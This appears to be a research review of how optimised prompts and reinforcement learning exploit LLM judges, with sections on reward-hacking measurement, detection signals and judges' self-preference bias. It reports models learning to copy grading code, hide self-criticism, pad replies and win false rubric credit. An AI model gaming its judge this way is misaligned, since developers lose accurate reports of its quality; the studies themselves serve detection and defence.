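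Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, checked their gains with judges from other model families. Their optimiser runs two prompts on the same input and has a judge pick the better reply. It focuses on pairs of prompts whose order is still uncertain, occasionally adds rewrites of the current leader, and returns the prompt that beats the most rivals. On a set of web-search questions, one model, Llama 3.3, wrote the prompts, compared the replies and gave the final marks from 1 to 5, with reference answers supplied for the final marking.

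Wu and colleagues tested whether Llama favoured prompts that Llama had chosen. They took ten prompts from their own optimiser and ten from a competing one, SPO, and had four other models score the stored replies. Their prompts led by 0.18 points under Llama, 0.12 under Mistral-Large, 0.19 under GPT-4o, 0.20 under Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.09 under Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ten people also compared 20 pairs of replies that Llama had scored differently, and on average 87% of them agreed with Llama's ranking.

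So the lead did not come only from Llama's preferences. But SPO also tunes its prompts on an LLM judge's preferences. If both optimisers had produced a style that judges prefer, both sets of marks would be too high and the lead might look the same. The comparison included no unoptimised prompt that could have revealed this, and it covered only one of the study's four types of web question.

### Gains that an answer key confirmed

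Wu and colleagues' other experiment is stronger evidence, because the final score did not depend on a judge. They ran the optimiser on 16 multiple-choice reasoning tasks from the benchmark BIG-bench Hard. The optimiser received only the judge's preferences, never the right answers. They then compared the policy model's choices on test questions with the answer key. The optimised prompts beat the bare model on 14 of the 16 tasks. Many of the differences were small, but accuracy rose from 0.766 to 0.942 on puzzles about who is telling the truth, and from 0.499 to 0.641 on tracking seven shuffled objects.

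The judge, Llama, made many mistakes. When two prompts led to different answers, it picked the right one 85% of the time on the truth-telling puzzles and 89% on the shuffled objects, but only 59% on a task about recognising geometric shapes, little better than chance. Wu and colleagues tested how these mistakes affect the optimiser by giving it a fixed pool of 20 prompts for the shapes task. With a perfect judge, it found the best prompt within four rounds, but with Llama its leading prompt stayed at around sixth to eighth place.

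Even so, accuracy on shapes in the main experiment rose from 0.434 to 0.598. The judge's errors slowed the search without misdirecting it, as one would expect of errors that don't favour any particular wording. The optimiser found better prompts with a stronger judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which picked the right answer on shapes 87% of the time.

### Reading an optimised prompt for exploits

A developer can read an optimised prompt, unlike the weights of a trained model, and exploits in the prompt can be very obvious. One of Biddulph and Carroll's prompts told the model to look for grading code in the question and follow it "regardless of the question's content or factual accuracy".

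To measure how often prompts are this open, Biddulph and Carroll had GPT-5 judge whether each one told the model to use the exploit. Depending on the task, 78 to 87% of the prompts GPT-5 flagged did lead to the exploit in at least 40% of the cases where it was possible. GPT-5 also flagged most of the prompts that often caused the exploit. Two people who labelled a sample of the model judges' decisions agreed with them 88% of the time.

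These results make the method look somewhat better than it is, because in most runs the optimiser was told to write exploits down. For word chains, GPT-5 recognised the exploit in 93% of the relevant cases when the prompt came from such a run, but in only 32% when it came from the one ordinary run that used the exploit heavily. A single run is weak evidence, but most developers will be working with ordinary runs.

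Biddulph and Carroll then had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, delete the offending passages. This lowered the optimised score, raised the intended one and made the exploit less common. For word chains, when Gemini was told which exploit to look for, the average intended score rose from 0.39 to 0.49 and the share of replies using the exploit fell from 47% to 25%. When Gemini had only a general definition of cheating the scorer, the word-chain results stayed close to those before editing (0.41 and 43%), although on the other two tasks the general definition worked about as well as the specific one. Gemini had left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique", which look harmless to a reader who doesn't know that every user had asked for a critique. Whoever checks the prompt therefore needs to know what users will ask for and what the developer wants.

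Some prompts caused an exploit without describing it. One called the model "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", and the model copied the script's answer more often. Another encouraged jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID", and the model began to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. In an early version of the word-chain task, some prompts prohibited weak links and required every chain to have three words. The model often couldn't meet both requirements, so it used a weak link without disclosing it.

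A prompt may also contain no trace of an exploit because the model already uses it without being told to. In that early version, the model rarely criticised its own answers whatever the prompt said, so the optimiser had nothing to add. Likewise, if the kitchen-appliance shop's model already guesses confidently and the judge accepts the guesses, no sentence in the system prompt will look suspicious.

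Long prompts are harder to check, and much of their text may have no effect. Biddulph and Carroll found they could cut prompts to less than half their length while keeping at least 95% of the optimised score, and the exploit was still explicit in the shorter versions. Removing sentences that have no effect before checking a prompt would leave a reader with less to search through.

For narrow rules, Wahi suggests asking whether the rule would still be correct if someone replaced every test case tomorrow. A limit on contract length passes if it comes from the standard that governs such contracts, but not if the optimiser inferred it from three failing cases. The wording can be identical either way, so the reader has to know where the rule came from. Reviewing a rule also can't replace testing it. In Wahi's system, an LLM reviewer checked each change before it was tested, and six of the changes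 it approved lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3% on a suite.

### Why did some gains survive?

The clearest difference is how easily wording alone could change the verdict. The contract judge rewarded standard terms, the word-chain judge treated a confident commentary as accurate, and the judge of implausible beliefs rewarded agreement. In each case, one instruction could raise the score without improving what the developer wanted. On the multiple-choice reasoning tasks, prompts often led to different answers, and the judge had to choose between them. Confident wording might affect its choice on a given question, but a prompt that wins mostly by getting more answers right will also do well against an answer key.

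The law-exam gains are harder to interpret. They held up on different questions and with a different judge, but both judges used the same grading instructions, and nobody tested the gains against a different rubric or had lawyers mark a random sample of the answers. Biddulph and Carroll found the exploits in their study because they scored the replies against a separate statement of what they wanted. A similar check on the law exams might confirm the gains or show that they are smaller.

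The optimiser's instructions matter as well. Only Biddulph and Carroll varied them while keeping the task and judge the same, and exploits on the two judged tasks were much rarer when the instructions didn't ask for them. Gains may also be more real when the starting prompt is poor and leaves room for genuine improvement, but none of the five studies tested this.

Counting successes and failures across the studies would be misleading. Biddulph and Carroll built flaws into their tasks, and Wahi set out to list failures. Wu and colleagues were presenting a new optimiser, so they had reason to choose tasks where it could do well. No study took a representative set of specifications, optimised each one in the ordinary way, and had both people and held-out judges mark the results.

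The instructions were also mostly short prompts for narrow tasks. None was a full constitution or model spec, in which improving one behaviour can damage another that the judge isn't scoring. The closest precedent for a rule about admitting uncertainty, like the shop's, is the word-chain task, where the model was supposed to criticise its own answer. One in nine ordinary runs on that task ended up mostly suppressing the criticism.

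## What happens when a model is trained against the judge?

Constitutions and model specs also shape models through training, unlike the short prompts in those experiments. During training, a judge's verdicts change the model's weights, not just a few sentences of text.

### From specification to reward

According to *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic uses its constitution at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce training data such as rankings of possible replies. The approach goes back to *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which people supplied only a list of principles. A model judged which of two replies was better, researchers trained a preference model on those judgements, and the preference model supplied the reward.

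Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned Claude's constitution into a rubric of 329 criteria, such as whether a reply overstates certainty or gives excessively harsh feedback. LLM judges scored replies on 89 of these criteria, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores. Gaebler and colleagues then trained the model to imitate the highest-reward reply to each prompt. If a judge mistakes a stock phrase for honest doubt, a procedure like this trains the model to use that phrase.

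Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, a judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The judge has to score far more replies than it does when a prompt is revised. In the medical experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, a team at Scale AI, the model went through 12,519 questions five times and wrote 16 replies to each on every pass, so the judge scored about a million replies. The kitchen-appliance shop's judge scored 50 per draft.

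### What does not carry over to prompts

A prompt can state the criteria, but a model in training usually has to discover what earns reward by trial and error. When Mahmoud and colleagues put each question's rubric into the untrained model's prompt, its medical score rose from 0.25 to 0.75, as scored by a panel of stronger judges. No trained version matched that without seeing the rubric. This comparison is biased towards prompting, because many of the criteria stated facts that belonged in the answer. Still, how fast a model improves or starts to exploit its judge during training is a poor guide to how fast either would happen with prompt revision.

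Training can reward an exploit only after the model happens to produce it, whereas an optimiser that reads the judge's comments can write the exploit directly into the prompt.

Trained habits can spread beyond the situation in which they earned reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how this happened in ChatGPT, which used to offer a "Nerdy" personality whose system prompt asked for playful language. The reward meant to encourage this personality happened to favour replies that mentioned goblins and gremlins. OpenAI does not say whether an LLM judge supplied this reward. During training, these words became more common under the Nerdy prompt, and they increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without it. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, but the next model, whose training had begun before the company found the cause, mentioned the creatures even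 more often. By contrast, a bad sentence in a system prompt has no effect once the developer deletes it.

The kinds of mistakes a judge makes and what its rubric leaves out are more likely to carry over, because both can mislead a developer regardless of how the replies were produced.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a reference panel that played no part in training. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit, and asked how much of that new credit the whole panel rejected:

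Exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

The sums run over all test questions and their criteria, and w is the weight of a criterion. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and J is 1 if all three panel models reject it. Both are 0 otherwise. If a model newly earns credit on ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

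| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training (medicine, science) | 83%, 76% | 92%, 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
| HealthBench score (0.214 before training) | Peaked at 0.293, ended at 0.277 | Peaked at 0.319, ended at 0.316 |

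On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak judge lost about a fifth of its gain after the peak but still ended well above its starting score. The 65% also covers only the newest credit, so it does not mean that most of what the model learned was fake. The rate can rise because real gains become rarer. Some of the new credit is also noise, since a criterion that the judge accepts, rejects at the next check and later accepts again counts as new each time it returns. The rise in the rate is therefore more informative than its level. The rise was similar, at about 25 points, when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. They ran each set-up only once.

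The remaining 15–28% under the strong judge is harder to interpret. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they count a credit as false only if all three panel models reject it. But when they compared the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers, the strong judge scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that weighs passes and fails equally, the panel models scored between 79 and 81, and the weak judge scored about 75. So when the strong judge and the panel disagree, the panel may well be wrong.

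The judges' false credits fell into the three types described earlier: partly met criteria, unstated content, and content that was merely related or on topic. The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of basic limits in checking replies against a rubric, rather than one model's quirks. The rubrics may also explain part of it. If many criteria combine two requirements, any judge will make many of its mistakes on those criteria, and splitting them would help whichever judge the developer uses. The similar proportions also don't show that both judges wrongly credit the same replies.

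### When the rubric leaves something out

The model still fit the rubric itself when trained with the strong judge. After the medical run with that judge, the panel models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's replies on 78.4% when they didn't.

Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the average reply grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the panel rated replies without the rubric on a seven-point scale, ratings rose by 1.07 for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall.

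The judges without a rubric were still told to count false claims and to rate a long list containing several errors below a shorter, accurate reply, so an ordinary reader might not have preferred the original model as strongly. The loss of accuracy also appeared in a separate count, which found more false claims in the longer replies. For a given question, replies that met more of the presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no larger. The model seems to have made more errors mainly because it said more.

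The panel models were stronger than the training judge, came from different developers and had no influence on training. Even so, when they used the old rubric, they overlooked what it left out and approved replies that they otherwise rated worse.

Rubrics with more penalties may reduce the disagreement. HealthBench puts 22.5% of its weight on things to avoid, and verdicts with and without its rubric agreed on 58.5% of questions, compared with 27.8% on the original medical set. The questions also differed, so the penalties may not explain the whole gap. Gaebler and colleagues partly balanced their constitution rubric by scoring excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback as separate criteria. The shop could likewise add a criterion against expressing doubt when the fact sheet settles the question.

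*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes looking for such gaps before training by simulating how a model might exploit the rubric, then repairing it. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead hides a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that the model can't rely on the same criteria each time. Hiding 30 to 50% of the criteria led to the best scores from a stronger judge on questions unlike those used in training. This method makes the listed criteria harder to exploit, but it doesn't add any that are missing.

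### A warning signal from the model itself

Running a panel of three leading models throughout training is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which needs no other judge. It measures how closely the model's ordinary replies resemble those it would write if shown the rubric.

At each check, the model answers a question ten times with the rubric in its system prompt. The developer then calculates how likely the same model would have been to write each answer with the rubric and without it:

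Δ = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)], per token

A token is a word or piece of a word. The gap Δ is usually negative because the answers are more likely when the model can see the rubric. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap stopped improving within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, while the training judge's score rose until the end or close to it. In the weak-judge medical runs, across three model sizes, stopping where the gap was smallest would have given a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81% below for stopping at the training judge's highest score. Both losses are small because most of the real gain remained despite the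 exploitation.

The signal works because the model already writes good answers when it can see the rubric. The signal can't detect what the rubric omits. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, even though the panel liked the final replies less without the rubric. A developer also needs access to the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide in full.

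### Does a more capable judge prevent exploitation?

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths problems. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the right answer. Wang tested 12 combinations of model and judge.

The judges came to accept more answers in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded acceptance, but average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than 0.04. Accuracy mostly held steady with the three strongest judges and fell with weaker ones. In the worst case, the smaller model's accuracy dropped from 0.33 to 0.02 while the judge accepted every answer. The wrong answers the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with a wrong plan or an arithmetic mistake.

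To check whether the models were too small to improve under any reward, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 0.054 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096), so the judges were why it had not improved before. The smaller model's gain of 0.022 was too small to distinguish from zero, so its flat results under the judges are weak evidence about judging. Its steep falls, however, can be attributed to the judges, because its accuracy stayed at about 0.32 under the correct-answer reward.

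Wang measured the depth of exploitation by how far the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers had moved from its starting value towards 100%, so 0 means no change and 1 means every wrong answer passes. Judge accuracy was the chance that the judge, before training, scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between accuracy and depth was −0.69, so more accurate judges tended to be exploited less. Modest differences in accuracy went with large differences in depth. For the smaller model, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters had accuracies of 0.885, 0.842 and 0.829, and depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

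Twelve combinations are too few to establish whether the judge's own ability matters or its lead over the model it grades. The two measures overlap, and the interval for the difference between their correlations with depth reaches zero. The interval around −0.69 runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and it should probably be wider still because the combinations share models and judges. One comparison counts against the idea that only the lead matters. A 3-billion-parameter judge grading the smaller model had a larger lead than a 7-billion-parameter judge grading the larger one, yet training fooled the smaller judge 3.5 times sooner. Only one judge was smaller than the model it graded, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did, so the study can't show what happens when a model is clearly better at the problems than its judge.

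*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports a case where the more accurate of two related judges was exploited more often. Its accuracy on the model's ordinary answers was 0.979, against 0.933 for the other judge, but it was exploited in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one. This is probably because the exploits were replies with no real solution in them, such as a bare claim to be correct, which rarely turn up among ordinary answers. In Wang's experiments, the judge accepted normal-looking wrong solutions, a weakness that a test on ordinary answers does measure.

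### Which blind spots does training find first?

A blind spot matters in training only if the model produces the kind of reply that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiplied how often the model produced a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They call the result the pattern's exposure and express it as rewarded replies per training step. If the model writes 256 replies per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and that the judge wrongly accepts 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. One that appears in 1% and that the judge wrongly accepts 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times, so the model should find the first pattern sooner even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

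Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 main runs with seven judges and 14 known patterns. The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the runs, and the first pattern to spread was always the one with the highest exposure. Predictions based only on the judge's error rate would have been right in 6 of those 12 runs, and predictions based only on the model's habits would have been right in 2. Lyu and colleagues also chose six further runs in which exposure and one of its two factors pointed to different patterns, and the predictions they recorded before training were all correct.

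Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares replies to the same question, and on a hard question an exploit is often the only reply that earns a reward, so it has a larger effect on the weights. The forecast also covers only the first exploit. In six runs, a second pattern spread later, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. In two runs, blocking the leading pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps before another pattern replaced it.

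These runs don't show how often exploitation would happen naturally. Before training, only 19 of the model's 174,760 replies fitted any of the 14 patterns, so Lyu and colleagues first taught it to produce them by adding examples to its fine-tuning data. Without those examples, no pattern spread within 300 steps. Rarity doesn't protect prompt revision in the same way, because one sentence in a prompt can make a rare kind of reply standard.

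Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied when reward hacking begins, using a testbed called CHERRL. They added a bonus to an ordinary LLM judge's score whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as certain words, a particular format or praise for itself. Because they recorded the bonus separately, they could see when the model began to exploit it. They defined the onset as the training step by which the bonus had clearly raised the total score and the feature had become common in high-scoring replies.

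Exploitation appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and task, starting between step 68 and step 478. It started earlier for features that were already relatively common in good replies. Exploitation of favoured words and a warm tone, which were about as common in good replies as in bad ones, began by step 116. Exploitation of self-praise, which was more common in bad replies, took more than 450 steps to begin. Six runs are too few to rule out other explanations, but the order stayed the same when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus. If this holds more widely, a judge that readily passes replies containing "I may be mistaken, but" is a particular risk for the shop, because good answers to doubtful questions often contain similar words.

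Exploits seemed to spread faster after onset when the model could produce them more easily. The format feature spread much more slowly than the others. When asked for it directly, the model produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the others.

In the two remaining combinations, the model did not exploit the bonus, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare for the model to discover in time. A short run can therefore miss a blind spot that causes trouble in a longer one. Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of exploitation by comparing early and late replies, without access to the separate bonus. It found all six onsets, with an average error of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined each step in isolation missed three, because a single self-praising reply can look harmless without knowing how rare such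 replies were earlier in training.

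## Do judges favour their own outputs?

Developers often use the same model to write replies and to judge them. In the law-exam study, for example, Qwen3-32B graded its own answers and those of other models. A model that judges its own replies may have self-preference bias, a tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants.

A judge that gives its own answers high scores isn't necessarily biased, because the answers may deserve them. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that seemed to favour its own answers but had slightly underrated them. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's on 52.3% of instructions, while Llama preferred Qwen's on only 50.0%. Three other models, voting together, preferred Qwen's answers on 54.5%.

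### Early findings

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that the better a model could tell its own news summaries from others', the more strongly it favoured its own. This suggested that judges might recognise their own writing and reward it.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) compared eight models' verdicts with people's votes on pairs of chatbot replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. The paper measures bias as the difference between these two rates, and GPT-4's, at 52 percentage points, was the largest of the eight.

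An impartial judge could produce a difference like that, because people's votes are noisy. Suppose that one model's reply is better in 95% of pairs, that people vote for the worse reply 10% of the time, and that the judge always picks the better one. People then vote for the rival in 14% of pairs, but the rival's reply is worse in about two-thirds of those. The judge agrees with people 99% of the time when they vote for the stronger model and 32% when they vote for the rival. The measured bias would be 0.67, even though the judge favours neither model. People did prefer GPT-4's reply in 88% of its pairs, so some of the 0.52 may have come from noise.

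Wataoka and colleagues also proposed that self-preference might be a side effect of judges favouring familiar text. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and a model's own writing tends to have low perplexity for that model. Most of the judges they tested rated low-perplexity replies higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written them. They couldn't test this on GPT-4, the most biased judge, because its perplexities were not available.

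### Separating favouritism from poor judgement

Chen and colleagues measure bias with the DBG score, which is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the win rate "gold" judgements give those answers. In their model, the judge prefers its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the true difference in quality, b is the bias, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would prefer it with probability σ(δ), so the DBG score is the average of σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) over all instructions. The same bias has more effect when the two answers are close in quality. If b is 0.4, the probability that the judge prefers its own answer rises from 50% to 60% when the answers are equally good, but only from 88% to 92% when δ is 2.

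The gold judgements came from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Human annotators agreed with these judgements on 74 of 100 comparisons, so the judgements are only a rough standard.

A judge can also get a high DBG score because it is incompetent rather than biased. A judge that chooses at random picks its own answer half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 10% of comparisons, its DBG score is 40 points. Chen and colleagues found a score of 41.7 for a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model paired with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and only 2.1 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. They conclude that larger judges are less biased, but the smallest model may have scored high because it was unable to judge.

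In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) added a control for this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and recorded how often it still voted for that answer. Then they replaced its answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one and repeated the test. If a judge votes for its own wrong answer 60% of the time and for the other model's wrong answer 55% of the time, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference.

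They reran four earlier studies in this way, with 37,448 comparisons, and on average only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. On the news summaries, GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summary almost half the time, but voted for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. These results come from 59 and 104 examples, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

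The average combines judges with no bias and judges with a lot of it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, 23.3 percentage points more than for other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 0.3 points. Two answers can be wrong to different degrees, but the results were similar when Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge.

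### False passes on objective criteria

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges favour their own outputs even when a program can check the rubric's criteria. They used IFEval, which has 541 prompts with instructions such as using no commas, and LiveCodeBench, which has programming problems. For LiveCodeBench, they turned each of 5,685 tests of the code into a criterion. Twelve models wrote outputs, and each model judged the outputs of all twelve, including its own.

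Their measure, the HSPP ratio (for "harmful self-preference propensity"), looks only at criteria that an output fails:

HSPP ratio = false-pass rate on the judge's own outputs / average false-pass rate on outputs from other model families

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were clearly higher. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio was 20.15.

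| Judge and benchmark | False passes, own outputs | False passes, unrelated outputs | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout, LiveCodeBench | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5, HealthBench | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | 2.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HealthBench | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | 7.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, HealthBench | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | −7.1 |

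A ratio can be large because its denominator is small. GPT-5 rarely passed other models' faulty code, so even a modest false-pass rate on its own code would have given a high ratio. On HealthBench, GPT-5's ratio is well above Gemma's, but Gemma's difference in points is more than twice as large. The rates also don't reflect how often a model fails. GPT-5's code failed only 337 of the 5,685 tests, and GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of those failures. That would raise its overall pass rate by about 2.3 points, which matters in a close comparison but is a much smaller effect than readers might infer from "20 times".

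Strong models may also make subtler mistakes that are harder for any judge to notice. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. The ratio was then 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1 against GPT-oss-120B and 12.3 against Qwen3 235B, all with wide margins of error. So difficulty may explain part of the 20, but not all of it. The rest isn't necessarily favouritism, because a model that misread the problem when writing the code may misread it again when checking. This control can't separate the two explanations.

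More reasoning didn't reduce self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues set Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reason more before judging IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio stayed around 1.5 to 1.7 at every reasoning setting.

### Bonuses on a medical benchmark

HealthBench's criteria are more subjective, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five judges as the standard. After subtracting each judge's average leniency, they found that GPT-5 gave itself a bonus of about 4.6 points out of 100. GPT-5 led the next model by 8 points under the majority vote, so the bonus would not have changed its rank. But the next two models were only 2.5 points apart, and a 4.6-point bonus could have reversed their order.

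Other judges showed no bias, or a bias against their own outputs. Six of the 12 had false-pass ratios of 1 or lower on HealthBench, and five scored themselves lower than their general leniency would predict. The two measures sometimes disagree because a score also depends on which criteria a judge wrongly rejects and how much each criterion counts. Llama 4 Scout, for example, had a ratio of 0.80 but scored itself 2.6 points higher than its leniency would predict.

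Judges seemed to favour their own outputs more on some kinds of criteria. Judging its own output raised a judge's odds of an overly favourable verdict about 6.5 times more on criteria about communication than on criteria without a topic label, though this estimate is very uncertain (interval 1.1 to 38). The factor was about 2.1 for emergency referrals and global health, and 1.5 for complex responses. The effect was slightly larger, by a factor of 1.08, on criteria that describe something undesirable than on positive ones. Criteria labelled "hedging", the closest to the kitchen-appliance shop's rule about admitting doubt, showed no clear effect.

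### How widespread is the bias?

Another way to control for differences in quality is to compare how different judges rank the same answer. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without being told which model had written them. Answer Rank Bias is the average rank an answer received from the other seven judges minus the rank it received from the model that wrote it. If the other judges ranked an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias is +2.

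All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This calculation slightly overstates the bias, because a judge that moves its own answer up one place pushes the other seven down by a total of one place, making the ranks from other judges slightly too low. Compared with a panel without self-preference, the average would be about 1.07 places.

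Other measures gave different results for the same judges. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.2 places higher than the other judges did, but gave them rubric scores 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. A strict judge can do both, because it may score everything low and still put its own answer near the top. The Qwen3.8 judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 18.8% of the time, but the other judges ranked those answers even lower.

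Answer Rank Bias can't show which judge is right. A model may apply its own standard for a good medical answer both when writing and when ranking. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers in Ansari and colleagues' study, so some judges may have been right to rank their own answers higher.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found much less agreement in the direction of the bias. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 general instructions, and treated answers within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale as equally good. They then counted how often a model acting as judge chose its own answer from such a pair, whichever answer came first. To remove the effect of a general preference for, say, long answers, they subtracted how often the judge chose a given answer when neither was its own.

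By this measure, eight judges favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

A judge that can't tell good answers from bad may also look neutral. Llama-3.2-3B so rarely made the same choice in both orders that its rates were below 1% with or without its own answers. Yang and colleagues therefore tested the judges on pairs where one answer was obviously better, and separately classified those that chose correctly less than 80% of the time. Of the 13 judges that passed, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others, and three did neither.

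These classes show that a capable judge isn't necessarily impartial, but they are too uncertain to use as a list of safe judges. The two scoring models, whose scores determined which answers counted as equally good, agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.66. Some of the figures also conflict. For one Qwen model, Yang and colleagues report biases of 0.34, 0.47 and 0.54 on three types of task that made up 86% of the instructions, but only 0.12 overall.

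A judge's bias also seems to depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers in Yang and colleagues' test, and its ratio was 0.93 on HealthBench but 1.78 on LiveCodeBench. A developer would therefore have to measure the bias on the kind of output the specification governs.

### Familiar style, recognition and labels

Wataoka and colleagues' explanation has some support. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two models' answers in the same style, such as a humorous one, while barely changing the content. After one such rewrite, the DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Style therefore seems to account for part of the measured bias, at least in these pairs.

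Low perplexity doesn't fully explain self-preference. When Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs that were highly familiar to the judge, its own outputs still had a false-pass ratio of 1.48 on LiveCodeBench. Recognition made a larger difference. They asked nine judges whether each output was their own, and the ratio for the judges' own code was 1.88 when they recognised it and 0.72 when they didn't. This fits Panickssery and colleagues' account, but the causation could be reversed if judges are more likely to claim code that they think is correct.

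In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then scored their own and one another's selections without labels. The selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier could identify which model had made them 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Seven of the ten models gave their own selections higher average scores. But the average bias was only 0.003 on a seven-point scale after Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

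They take this as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own selection should match its preferences. It is weaker evidence against Wataoka and colleagues' version, which concerns wording, because every model here used the same sentences. Biases also varied considerably between judges, so an average near zero doesn't mean each judge was neutral.

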